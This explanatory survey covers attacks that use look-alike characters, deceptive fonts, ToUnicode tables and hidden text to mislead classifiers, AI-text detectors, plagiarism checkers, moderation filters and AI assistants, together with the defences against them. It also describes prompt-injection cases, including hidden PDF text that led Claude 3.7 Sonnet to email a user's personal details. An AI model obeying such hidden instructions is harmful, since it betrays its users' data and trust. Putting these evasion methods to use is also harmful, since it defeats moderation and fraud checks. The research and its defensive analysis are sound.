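Roadhouse and colleagues combined ranking with look-alike characters for a 2024 competition on misleading text. This table gives the share of verdicts they changed when the classifier was a version of BERT. For comparison, it also gives results for replacement words suggested by Mistral, a language model, and for TextFooler, an older attack program.

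| Task | Average words per text | Look-alikes | Words from Mistral | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 misinformation | 27 | 91% | 90% | 74% |
| Biased news | 605 | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Fact-checking | 38 | 73% | 94% | 70% |
| Propaganda | 21 | 47% | 92% | 75% |
| Rumours | 253 | 37% | 30% | 41% |

Look-alikes worked about as well as replacement words on three of the five tasks and clearly worse on fact-checking and propaganda. Restricting the changes to the beginnings and ends of words lowered the success rate on all five. Roadhouse and colleagues suspect that long texts are harder because they need more changes, and that the propaganda texts were hard because they were short. Length can't be the whole explanation, because biased news had by far the longest texts and the attack still changed 90% of the verdicts.

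The entry came fifth of six teams on the competition's overall score but second when people judged how well the altered texts kept their meaning. The overall score relied partly on BLEURT, a trained model that compares the meaning of two texts. BLEURT gave the look-alike texts only 0.56 to 0.77, probably because it also works from character codes. If so, the overall score undervalues the attack. However, the program received the classifier's exact score after every attempt, which favoured the attacker.

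### Plagiarism checkers

A plagiarism checker looks for wording that a submission shares with earlier texts. A student can copy a page and remove the matches by replacing some letters with look-alikes, and the page will still look the same to the teacher. *Plagiarism Detection in Texts Obfuscated with Homoglyphs* (Alvi, Stevenson and Clough, 2017) reported that most checkers of the time could not detect copying disguised this way. The researchers tested two remedies on data from a 2015 plagiarism-detection competition, and the two performed about equally.

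One remedy used the confusables list to restore the ordinary letters. The other, which needed no list, compared words of the same length by their normalised Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which they differ divided by their length. The words "cash" and "cаsh" with a Cyrillic а differ at one position in four, so their distance is 0.25 and the checker can treat them as a likely match. But "cash" and "cast" have the same distance, so the checker needs a run of near matches before it can suspect copying.

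The trick is now well known, and Turnitin, which sells a widely used plagiarism checker, says students can commonly find these techniques on YouTube and social media. The company says its checker automatically swaps out look-alike characters when it scans a submission, so that they do not affect the report on copied text. This is the company's description of its product, not the result of an independent test. The checker also flags replaced characters and hidden text for the teacher, though Turnitin warns that a flag does not always mean there is a problem.

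### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text relies on the wording alone, because it has no earlier document to match. *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) tested seven such detectors on text containing look-alikes. The study used five datasets, each with 1,000 texts by people and 1,000 by AI, and replaced either 5% to 20% of the characters at random or every character that had a look-alike.

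They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of AI and human texts that the detector labels correctly. FP is the number of human texts it labels as AI, and FN is the number of AI texts it labels as human. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. F1 would have been misleading here. In one test, DetectGPT labelled almost every text as AI. Because half the texts were AI-written, its F1 was 0.67 even though its MCC was 0.

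The average MCC was 0.64 on the original texts. It fell to 0.17 with 5% of the characters replaced, 0.01 with 20%, and −0.01 with all possible replacements. On one dataset, the MCC of ArguGPT, a trained classifier, fell from 0.94 to 0 with 5% replaced. Another detector, Ghostbuster, still had an MCC of 0.73 on student essays at 5%, but this had fallen to 0 by 20%.

The cause depends on the kind of detector. Several of them use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

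Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the preceding tokens. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models usually generate likely words. For example, a text of four tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a perplexity of 2. If a look-alike character splits one of those tokens into two fragments with a probability of 1/1,000 each, the perplexity rises to about 24, and the text looks much less like AI writing. In an example from *SilverSpeak*, replacing 10% of the characters changed 70% of the tokenisation.

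Trained classifiers fail differently. Creo and Pudasaini plotted how one such classifier, ArguGPT, represents texts internally. Unaltered human and AI writing formed two separate groups, but the altered texts formed a third group in which human and AI writing were mixed, so the classifier could no longer tell them apart.

The seventh detector looked for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a language model leaves in its own output. In the scheme they tested, each token determines a "green" list of tokens that the model will favour next. The detector counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens and compares the count with the share γ that chance would produce:

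z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, an unwatermarked text would have about 50 green tokens by chance. A watermarked text with 110 would have a z of about 9.8, which is far too high to be chance. Replacing a character with a look-alike changes its token and the green list for the next token, so the count falls towards 50. With 10% of the characters replaced, the detector did no better than chance.

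As more characters were replaced, five of the seven detectors labelled more of the altered texts as human. DetectGPT and Ghostbuster did so at low replacement rates but labelled nearly everything as AI at high ones. A student trying to evade detection could therefore have been accused of using AI if he replaced too many characters, as could an honest student whose essay contained the same characters.

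Shill and Nandi examined that second danger in 2026. They altered human and AI texts and ran nine detectors on them, each set to flag about 1% of unaltered human writing. These are five of the results for look-alikes.

| Detector | AI texts caught, unaltered | AI texts caught, altered | Human texts flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 8% | 1% |
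| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38% | 61% | 70% |
| Lastde | 41% | 69% | 71% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Lastde and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged text altered with look-alikes whether a person or an AI had written it, so the detectors would seem to have improved if tested only on AI texts.

Most of the damage is reversible. Shill and Nandi mapped look-alikes back to ordinary letters with a table of 47 pairs, nearly all Cyrillic or Greek, and the nine detectors recovered to between 86% and 104% of their original detection rates. The full confusables list removed more of the substituted characters but did not work better. It rewrote 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors flag more innocent writers. One reason is that it maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital I becomes a small l. But the short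 table had an advantage because Shill and Nandi matched it to the attack they were testing, and an attacker who knew the table could choose other characters.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports a similar recovery. With 20% of the characters replaced, 41% of AI texts escaped a classifier built on the RoBERTa language model. Correcting the characters with a table of look-alikes reduced that to 2%. NFKC, a standard form of Unicode normalisation, made no difference, because it treats a Cyrillic а as a valid letter and leaves it unchanged. The classifier was poor to begin with. At its normal setting it also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as AI, and a detector that flags most text can easily catch nearly every AI text.

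Recovery was less complete in *NormDetect* (2026), which set a stricter limit of one false alarm per 1,000 human texts. Look-alikes reduced the share of AI texts caught from 75.5% to 4.2%, and normalisation raised it to 56.3%. The paper also warns that a mapping table applied everywhere rewrites characters in people's names, web addresses and program code. Creo and Pudasaini make the same point about scientific articles, where Greek letters are normal.

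In a test from *IdeaLens* (2026) with 1,533 AI-written texts that contained look-alikes, the detector EditLens caught 4% and Pangram 4, a commercial detector, caught all of them. The test included no human-written texts, so it cannot show whether Pangram 4 restores the ordinary letters or treats look-alikes as a sign of AI. If it does the latter, it could wrongly flag people who follow Dilworth's advice and put look-alikes into their own writing to stay anonymous.

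## Fonts and hidden text in document files

A program can find look-alike characters in the stored text, such as a Cyrillic а in an English word, by checking each character against a table of known look-alikes. A deceptive font may leave no evidence in the stored text, so a defender has to examine the font itself or the rendered page.

### How a font links codes to shapes

A font file contains numbered glyphs and a table, the character map or cmap, that gives the glyph number for each code point. In TrueType, a font format common on Windows and Macs, the map can group neighbouring code points into segments, each with its own offset. Software finds a glyph by addition:

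glyph number = code point + offset

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a font in which the letter a has code point 97 and an offset of 100, so software draws glyph 197. The digit 3 has code point 51 and its own segment. If somebody changes its offset to 146, software draws glyph 197 for it too, and every stored 3 appears on the screen as an a, although a text search still finds a 3.

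This matters mainly because Word and PDF files can embed their own fonts instead of using only those already on the reader's computer. Without embedding, a computer that lacked the author's font would substitute one with letters of different widths, which would change where lines and pages break. Tritium's *Noroboto*, a 2026 article by a company that makes document software for lawyers, points out that page numbers can have legal meaning, so rejecting every file with an embedded font is no solution. TrueType fonts can contain a flag that specifies whether the font may legally be embedded, as von Seggern (2018) notes in slides for the PDF Association, but the flag does not show whether the shapes match the codes.

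PDF adds a second place where the displayed glyphs and the underlying characters can differ. The drawing commands on a PDF page use codes to select glyphs, and these codes need not be Unicode code points. An optional table, ToUnicode, maps each code to a character so that people can copy and search the text and screen readers can read it aloud. In a harmless example from *CMaps*, part of the documentation for the PDF library pypdf, the table maps the byte 1B to U+FB00, a single character for a joined ff. According to van der Slikke-Kirillov's *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice*, the PDF specification defines both how glyphs are drawn and how this table works, but does not require them to agree.

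### PDF Mirage

*PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) used this gap to attack three kinds of service that extracted the stored text from PDFs and ignored the fonts.

One target was the automatic assignment of papers to reviewers at academic conferences. The conference INFOCOM used a system that compared the distinctive words in a submission with those in each reviewer's own publications. An author colluding with a reviewer could put the reviewer's distinctive words in the file and use custom fonts to display the paper's real text. Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the system with 114 committee members from a security conference and 2,094 of their papers, then tested the attack on 100 other papers. They could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer, and also tried matching one paper to three reviewers at once. *No more Reviewer #2* (Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues, 2023) showed that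 a program can also adapt a paper in other ways so that the assignment system picks the reviewers the author wants.

The second target was the plagiarism checker Turnitin. A student could store gibberish and use a font that displayed it as the copied essay. The checker would then find no matches, which is suspicious because any two essays share some common phrases. Markwood and colleagues therefore left some of the text unscrambled. They tested ten published papers and aimed for a similarity score of 5% to 15%, which a teacher would consider normal.

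For the third attack, they submitted five well-known papers to search engines as PDFs whose stored text differed from the text readers saw. This took about 84 fonts, one for each glyph. Google indexed the files, but the attack failed there and the files later disappeared from its results. The attack worked on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, although Yahoo's spam detection caught the files at first. A search could therefore lead people to a document that showed something unrelated to their query, such as advertising.

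These services may have changed in the nine years since, so the results are weak evidence of how they behave now. But many AI tools also extract a document's text without checking how the page is displayed, which makes them vulnerable to the same trick.

### The Noroboto tests

The idea for Noroboto came from a software bug. In an early version of the article *Noroboto*, Miller (2026) explains that he was replacing Tritium's PDF software when copied text came out with a stray space and missing letters. The font drew a double t as one glyph whose code had no ordinary Unicode meaning. He wondered whether somebody could use such faults to gain an advantage over an opponent, and recruited a team from LegalQuants, a legal-technology group, to find out. Tritium published the results on 22 May 2026.

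The team first disguised an entire contract. They replaced its letters with code points from the Private Use Areas, which Unicode leaves free for anyone to define. The embedded font displayed each code point as a normal letter of the right width. The contract looked unchanged, but anyone who copied its text got garbage.

In the first version, each letter had a single private code. ChatGPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex at a high-effort setting, recovered the text by treating the codes as a simple substitution cipher and by finding the letters' original names, which the team had left in the font file. The team then removed the names, gave each letter four codes to be chosen from at random, and slightly varied the outlines so that a program could not group matching shapes. These changes seemed to defeat the cipher-solving. But when the leading models had their reasoning modes on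 and could run other programs, they still recovered the text by rendering the document and applying OCR to the image.

Free versions of AI models often failed, and some made up the contents, including one that gave "Google, Inc." as the party disclosing its secrets. Tritium adds that OCR can recover the words, but the software then loses the layout information in the Word file and may no longer be able to suggest edits automatically.

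In the second test, the team disguised only the term of a confidentiality agreement that extended the duty of secrecy to "successors and assigns", meaning whoever later takes over a party's business or rights. They then asked the platforms whether anything in the document extended the duty in this way. Some platforms, particularly inexpensive ones, gave the wrong answer for the Word file.

The third test replaced the stored word with another real word. On the screen, the contract was governed by Maryland law, but the stored text had "Delaware" instead. Both names have eight letters, which made the substitution easier.

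| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | D | e | l | a | w | a | r | e |
| On the screen | M | a | r | y | l | a | n | d |

A font normally gives each code point one shape, so this word needs more than one font. The stored e has to appear as an a in the second position and as a d in the last, and the stored a has to appear first as a y and then as an a. A defender can look for font changes in the middle of a word, since an honest author has little reason to make them.

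Every platform the team tested reported Delaware law when given the Word file, and most did so with the PDF.

| Version | Text the software received | Tools misled | Tools that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete disguise | Meaningless codes | Many free models | Leading models that rendered the page and used OCR |
| One term disguised | Readable text with a gap in it | Some platforms, mainly inexpensive ones, with Word | The remaining platforms |
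| Word replaced | Readable text with a different meaning | All with Word, most with PDF | The remaining platforms, with PDF only |

The smaller changes probably worked better because they gave the software no sign that anything was wrong. A capable system will try another method if a contract is full of meaningless codes, but it has no obvious reason to spend time and money rendering every page when the text makes sense. The team offers this explanation as a hypothesis and suspects that systems are more likely to skip rendering when documents are long. The explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it separately, for example by telling the same tools to render the page.

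These were small, informal tests. Tritium does not name most of the platforms or say how many there were or how often the team repeated each question. It also has a commercial interest because it is building a remedy into its product. Its claim that even the best models fail when a document is partly disguised goes further than its own account of the second test. The replacement result is the most convincing because it follows from how the tools work. A program that receives only the word "Delaware" cannot detect that the page shows "Maryland".

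A week later, van der Slikke-Kirillov described a PDF version for LegalQuants that uses the ToUnicode table. The page shows a settlement of $1,400,000 in a standard font, but the table maps the same character codes to "$400." and six characters that the AI tool discards. The six extra characters are needed because "$1,400,000." has eleven characters and "$400." has five.

In the Hacker News discussion *Noroboto* (piker, 2026), one commenter called such a trick fraudulent misrepresentation, but piker, who wrote the article under discussion, considered the legal question open in every jurisdiction. He doubted that a court would have much sympathy for someone who relied on an AI tool and signed a contract without reading it. He thought the trick better suited to contract negotiations than to litigation, where lawyers have a duty of candour to the court.

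The same mismatch can also protect text. ShieldFont, described in Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*, displays a web page normally but gives decoy text to programs that collect AI training data. One drawback is that screen readers would speak the decoys aloud to blind readers. A blind lawyer listening to the altered contract would likewise hear "Delaware".

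### Web pages and hidden instructions

Paz and others at the security company LayerX tried the trick on AI assistants in December 2025. Their web page contained fan fiction about a video game and a short string of apparent gibberish. A custom font displayed the gibberish as readable instructions that promised a hidden extra in the game, but following them would have given an attacker control of the visitor's computer. The page hid the fan fiction by shrinking it to one pixel and giving it the colour of the background. The font also scrambled it, so a visitor who enlarged it would still see nonsense.

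The researchers then asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. None found the danger, even when the questions hinted at it. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) compared the method to scams that persuade people to infect their own machines.

LayerX claims that the font can compromise every AI system on the market, but it tested only assistants that fetched a page's code without rendering it. The Noroboto tests suggest that a system that can render the page might do better, at least when the stored text includes a suspicious run of gibberish.

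LayerX reported the problem to the companies on 16 December 2025. Microsoft accepted the report, asked for the full 90 days before publication and, according to LayerX, was the only one to fix it. Google first gave the report a high priority and later closed it. Anthropic closed it the same day because its policy excludes social engineering (tricking people into harmful actions). But the visitor had asked whether the page was safe, and a tool that cannot check what the page looks like should at least disclose that limit, even though the attack targeted the visitor and not the model.

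A year before Noroboto, Xiong and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the font hides instructions from people while software receives them in full. The team wanted AI models to repeat a company slogan or a political view that a user could not see in the document. Yao Liu of the University of South Florida worked on both this paper and *PDF Mirage*.

| Format | Slogan | Political view |
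|---|---|---|
| PDF | 70% | 63% |
| Web page | 47% | 20% |

Repeating the hidden instruction in a document raised the success rate from 10% to as much as 50%. Instructions near the top also worked better than those at the bottom, but the placement figures are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per position. A difference between 30% and 40% may therefore be due to chance.

In another experiment, the user had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet access to a Gmail account, and the hidden text instructed the model to email a stranger personal details from the user's earlier messages. Blunt instructions succeeded 50% of the time for names and never for credit card or US Social Security numbers. Instructions disguised as routine requests succeeded 92% of the time for names and 20% or 30% of the time for the sensitive numbers. Xiong and colleagues call the wording decisive, but they found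 no statistically significant effect of wording, or of whether the user had previously asked the model to send an email. Only the sensitivity of the information clearly mattered, with each step up its three levels cutting the odds of success by about three-quarters. Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so the percentages are out of date, but the font trick does not depend on any particular model.

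### Checking the font

Tritium's proposed defence is to test each embedded font before relying on the text. The program draws a fixed set of letters and digits in the font, reads the picture by OCR and compares the result with the characters it meant to draw. It measures the difference by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

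accuracy = 1 − edit distance / text length

The test text is "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" in lowercase, then in uppercase, then the ten digits, all without spaces. The sentence contains every letter of the alphabet and is 35 letters long, so the whole text has 35 + 35 + 10 = 80 characters.

Suppose a font swaps capital M and D. When the program renders JUMPS and DOG, the font draws JUDPS and MOG. If OCR reads the picture correctly, two characters are wrong and the accuracy is 1 − 2/80 = 0.975. Tritium treats any score below 1 as suspicious because the program draws each character large and clear, though 0.975 would be excellent for a scanned document. In Tritium's own trial, Google's Noto font scored exactly 1 and a font with M and D swapped scored less.

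The threshold is strict enough to catch a single altered letter, so a single OCR mistake can also flag a legitimate font. For instance, OCR could easily misread a capital I as a lowercase l, or a capital O as a zero. Tritium tested only one legitimate font and one deceptive font, which is too few to tell how often this would happen.

A more basic problem is that an embedded font may contain only the letters a document uses, as Wermelinger (2025), an engineer at Pdf Tools, shows in his slides *Invisible Ink*. The font for a short notice with no q or z would fail a test that requires both letters. Markwood and colleagues avoided this in 2017 by testing only the characters that appear in the document. A document of 50,000 to 75,000 characters might require between 100 and 2,000 checks, far fewer than running OCR on every page would. Their patent, *Content masking attacks against information-based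 services* (Liu, Lu and colleagues), covers the same comparison of a character's code with an OCR reading of its shape.

The 2017 check also raised false alarms, for example when OCR read the Icelandic letter þ as a p. To reduce these, Markwood and colleagues listed characters that OCR commonly confused and accepted either one. They report that their check was faster and more accurate than OCR of whole documents. But a font could swap two characters that the check treats as interchangeable without setting off an alarm.

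Tritium's simple version also tests only unaccented letters and digits. A font that swapped the comma and the full stop would pass, even though it could display a stored price of $1.500 as $1,500. The check would also miss a completely disguised contract if the font drew its ordinary letters correctly and added deceptive shapes only for private codes, though a separate search for those codes would be easy to add.

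Ligatures are harder to check. A font can draw a sequence of characters as a single shape, as many fonts do with "fi". A commenter in the Hacker News thread noted that a check of individual letters could probably miss a font that drew each letter correctly but showed a different word for one sequence. The author replied that the team had not considered ligatures and would look into them. The check would also miss the false settlement amount, because that PDF used a standard font and its false text was in the ToUnicode table. To catch that, a program has to compare the drawn shapes with the text that other software extracts from the PDF, as well as checking the font's map.

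### Text hidden by colour or size

An author can hide text in a document without a special font by making it white on a white page, too small to see, or transparent, or by putting a picture over it. A person sees a blank space or the picture, while a program that extracts the text receives every word. Wermelinger gives the example of a job application with a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. A filter can easily spot a crude command, but hidden text that adds extra experience or a grander job title looks like part of an ordinary application.

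He also shows how a PDF can rearrange letters without direction controls. The file gives each glyph a position on the page, so it can store the letters in the order "parrot" but place them so the reader sees "raptor". Another trick uses an accessibility feature that lets an author supply different text for a passage, for instance for screen readers. Some extraction programs may take this text instead of the visible words.

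A blanket ban on invisible text would break useful documents. When someone scans a letter, the software often places an invisible layer of OCR text behind the picture so that people can search it. A check for white text also has to take account of the background, because white letters on a dark heading are perfectly normal. Wermelinger compares four countermeasures by cost and speed:

| Method | What it does | Cost | Speed |
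|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Looks for known tricks, such as a font size of zero | Low | Fast |
| Extraction by position | Reads the glyphs in the order they appear on the page | Medium | Fast |
| Render and compare | Removes text that makes no visible difference | High | Slow |
| Render and OCR | Reads the picture of the page | Very high | Very slow |

These ratings come from one engineer's slides, which also advertise his company's security program, but they suggest a sensible order. Reviewers can run a quick check on every file and save the slow methods for documents that look suspicious or are very important. Extraction by position would catch the rearranged letters but not white text, which is already in its proper place on the page.

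Some scientists have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 research papers on a public server, with lead authors from 14 institutions. The instructions were in white or tiny type and broadly asked for a favourable review. A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST called this inappropriate and said he would withdraw his paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a way to catch lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules.

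The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected that defence. They called the hidden instructions misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. They compared the instructions to a bribe, which is wrong to offer whether or not the reviewer is allowed to accept it. At the time, Springer Nature allowed AI in parts of the review process, while Elsevier banned reviewers from using it.

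Nikkei's count shows that some authors tried this, but it doesn't show whether any of them got a better review as a result. The PDF results from Xiong and colleagues suggest it could have worked on the models of the time, although those tests measured slogans and political views rather than verdicts on research.

Conference organisers can use the same method to catch reviewers who use AI to write their reviews. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), published a few months before the Nikkei report, proposes putting a hidden instruction in each paper's PDF. If a reviewer gives the file to an AI model, the resulting review will contain a watermark, such as a phrase the organisers can look for later. The study covers several ways to hide the instruction, including embedded fonts, as well as defences reviewers might use against it.

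Avoiding false accusations is statistically difficult when there are thousands of reviews. Suppose a conference has 10,000 reviews and wants at most a 1% chance of accusing even one innocent person. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of tests, so each review may have only a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. A threshold this strict can let many AI-written reviews through. The study's tests keep the same overall limit on false accusations but detect more AI-written reviews than the Bonferroni correction does. They also make no assumptions about how people write, an advantage over the AI-text detectors described earlier. A reviewer who wrote the review and used AI only to polish the wording would normally have no reason to upload the paper, so the hidden instruction would not reach the model.

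## What experiments on moderation filters have measured

Researchers have tested moderation filters on altered text in two main ways. Some used a program to search for the most damaging alteration, while others copied tricks that people already used online. The best-known results date from 2021 and 2023, and the companies may have improved their filters since. More recently, researchers have tested general language models, which some website owners now want to use as moderators.

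### How the search works

Suppose an attacker uses differential evolution, the search method in *Bad Characters*, to get a toxic comment past a classifier with at most two look-alike letters. The search program represents each candidate alteration as a short list of numbers that specify where the changes go and which characters to use. It starts with 32 random candidates, applies each one to the comment, and records the classifier's toxicity score for each altered version. Lower scores are better for the attacker.

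The program then tries to improve on each candidate in turn. It picks three others at random, a, b and c, and combines their numbers:

new number = a + F × (b − c)

F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2 that controls the step size. If the three candidates alter the letters at positions 3, 12 and 8 and F is 0.5, the new position is 3 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 5. The program calculates new values this way for a random selection of the old candidate's numbers, always at least one, and keeps the rest unchanged.

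Next, the program submits the comment with the new alteration. The new candidate replaces the old one only if its result is at least as good. After the last round, the attacker uses the best candidate. Boucher and colleagues allowed at most ten rounds, so one search needs about 32 + 10 × 32 = 352 scores from the model. They ran separate searches for each kind of alteration and each budget from zero to five.

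All of this works as a black-box attack, because differential evolution only compares the model's outputs. Some other attacks use the model's internal weights to calculate which change would increase its error fastest.

The search took 18 seconds on average per toxic comment, compared with 432 seconds per sentence for translation. Boucher and colleagues stopped after ten rounds because the results had mostly stopped changing. They expect a longer search or a larger population would find stronger alterations, so their figures are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. TextAttack, an open-source library for testing language software, now includes the method, so companies can try it on their own filters.

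### IBM's classifier and Perspective

Boucher and colleagues first attacked an open-source toxicity classifier from IBM. They used 250 sentences that people had labelled as toxic, taken from Wikipedia comments. The attacker could see the probability the classifier assigned to its verdict.

Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%. One deletion attack lowered the toxicity score of the insult with "coward" and "fool" described earlier from 96.8% to 8.2%.

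Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, even with a budget of five. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to handle these characters from its training data, but they think it more likely that the tokeniser ignored them. The test covered only the zero-width space, non-joiner and joiner, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle other invisible characters, such as the tag characters that spammers used in 2026.

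The team then repeated the experiment on Perspective, a Google toxicity-scoring service that many publishers used to moderate comments. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions also made Perspective less accurate, and larger budgets reduced accuracy further. But this test used only 50 sentences, so if the service caught half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The paper shows these results only in a chart, so it is difficult to compare them precisely with those for IBM's classifier.

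Both tests used only toxic sentences, so they measured how often the classifiers missed abuse, but not how often the same alterations would make the classifiers flag a harmless comment.

On another task, Boucher and colleagues found that ten imperceptible alterations were about as effective as five older attack methods that make visible changes. Making more alterations does not always help, though. When Creanga and Dinu tested look-alikes on their detector of AI-written text, 13% of texts evaded it with 5% of the characters replaced, 32% with 10% replaced, and 40% with 15% replaced. Replacing 20% did not raise the evasion rate further.

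### Forcing a particular answer

To get an insult past a filter, an attacker only needs the classifier to make a mistake. Forcing it to give one particular wrong answer is harder. Boucher and colleagues tested this on textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the pair "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud.", inserting five zero-width spaces reduced the probability the model gave to contradiction from 99.8% to 0.3%.

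For each of 100 examples, the researchers tried to force each of the three possible answers, for a total of 300 attempts. With five alterations, up to 80.0% of the attempts succeeded. This figure overstates the attack's success, because one of the three target answers was always the one the model already gave, so a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no alteration. If all of those attempts succeeded, the attack worked on about 70% of the rest.

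In that experiment, the attacker could see the probability of every answer. When he could see only the chosen answer, the success rate was 79.6%, a difference of about one attempt in 300. The small difference is surprising because most candidates produce the same wrong label, so without probabilities the program cannot tell which is closest to succeeding. It suggests that effective alterations are common enough to find almost at random, which fits Boucher's experience of making them by hand. It also means that hiding the probabilities is a weak defence for a moderation service.

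Targeted attacks also worked on two other kinds of classifier. Against a model that sorts text into six emotions, up to 79.2% of attacks succeeded with five alterations, compared with one in six without any. Against a model that labels names as people, places and so on, the highest success rate was 90.2%, but the researchers counted an attack as successful if even one token received the target label. Invisible characters had no effect on either model.

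### From one model to another

An attacker who cannot query a filter hundreds of times might find alterations that work on a different model and reuse them. Boucher and colleagues tested this with two commercial translation services, Google Translate and Microsoft Azure. They searched for damaging alterations on each service, using 20 sentences and only three rounds to limit the cost. They then gave each service the sentences prepared for the other.

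They measured the damage with BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation. The altered sentences lowered the quality of both services' translations, even though the search had run on only one of them. This is probably because the attacks exploit a weakness both services share, which is that they process unfamiliar character codes.

The paper reports no transfer experiment between two moderation services, and 20 sentences is a very small sample. An attack would also fail to transfer if the second filter removed the characters that had fooled the first.

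### What people do without a search program

Most people who try to get a message past a filter do so without a search program. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied the changes these people make to their messages. Three annotators read 2,000 messages in English and Chinese, from sources that included Twitter, a British forum about spam texts and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They labelled 1,476 messages as toxic and judged that the senders had deliberately altered 121 of them to evade moderation. The researchers sorted these alterations into eleven kinds.

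They then applied each kind to messages that a filter had correctly flagged and counted how many of the altered messages it missed. This approach, called metamorphic testing, relies on the principle that a change which preserves a message's meaning should not change how the filter classifies it. The researchers disguised every occurrence of the 20 words most typical of each collection of toxic messages.

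The table shows how often people used each kind of alteration and how often three commercial filters then missed abusive messages. The Google filter is Perspective.

| Alteration | Example | Share of altered messages | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word that sounds the same | nite for night | 36.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Abbreviation | ASAP | 15.7% | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
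| Word from another language | hola for hello | 14.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Extra symbols | H\*ell\*o | 13.2%, with extra letters | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Extra letters | Hellooo | Included above | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Look-alike character | α for a | 12.3% | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Masked letter | H\*llo | 7.4% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Space inside a word | Hell o | 6.6% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
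| Character split in two | VV for W | 5.0% | 30.9% | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Swapped letters | Waether | 4.1% | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Harmless text around the message | None | 2.5% | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Two letters joined | Eam for Earn | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The shares add up to almost 119%, presumably because some senders used several tricks in one message. More than a third of the altered messages contained a word that sounded like the intended one, three times the number that contained look-alikes.

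None of the eleven kinds used invisible characters or direction controls. One likely reason is that they are hard to type on an ordinary keyboard. But annotators reading messages on a screen would also have trouble noticing them, so the study cannot rule out their use.

Perspective did much better on look-alikes than on most other tricks, missing only 19.4% of the messages that contained them. Wang and colleagues suspect that commercial filters convert accented and foreign letters to ordinary ones before classifying a message. This may also explain why the result seems milder than that in *Bad Characters*. Wang and colleagues replaced each English letter with its closest match in the Greek or German alphabet, whereas the earlier team searched a large official list of look-alikes. A filter could easily convert the few dozen Greek and German substitutes back and still miss others.

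Simple rules evidently helped the Chinese filters too. Baidu's filter caught every message with extra symbols, and a Baidu patent describes a step that removes characters such as asterisks and percent signs. Both Chinese filters also caught every message with spaces inside words, while Perspective missed 68.2% of them.

Perspective's worst result, 83.9%, is less convincing because it came from abbreviations, for which the test program replaced English words with their first letters. Reducing an insult to one letter may fool a filter, but it may also leave readers unsure what the sender meant. Two annotators gave the altered messages an average toxicity score of 4.51 out of 5, but that average covers every kind of alteration, so the abbreviated messages could have scored low.

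The table is also a poor guide to which company had the best filter. Google's service seems to have received English messages and the other two Chinese ones, and the error rates exclude messages that the filters missed before any alteration. Google's filter flagged 1,306 of the 1,633 original abusive messages, and Baidu's flagged 985 of 1,515. Huawei's flagged 598 of 1,515, so it missed more than half of the abusive messages even when they were unaltered.

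On spam, the highest error rates were 82.5% for Huawei and 52.2% for Baidu, again for abbreviations. Google offered no spam check to test.

### Habits compared with optimised attacks

Wang and colleagues also compared users' tricks with two programs, PSO and BAE, that search for words to replace, in attacks on an abuse classifier based on BERT. PSO got 65.0% of the messages past the classifier and BAE 47.8%. PSO took 605 times as long as the users' tricks and BAE about 73 times as long, because both programs had to query the classifier repeatedly, while each of the users' tricks needed only one query per message.

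The researchers conclude that users' tricks also find more errors, since most of the tricks produced error rates above 85%. But those rates come from a ready-made BERT classifier, and it is unclear from the paper whether PSO and BAE attacked the same one. On a BERT classifier that the team trained itself, only four of the tricks produced error rates above 65.0%, and the most popular, words that sound the same, produced 62.5%. The users' tricks certainly need far fewer resources, but the evidence that they are more effective is weak.

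Nor does the comparison show how they would do against the search in *Bad Characters*, because PSO and BAE change the visible words.
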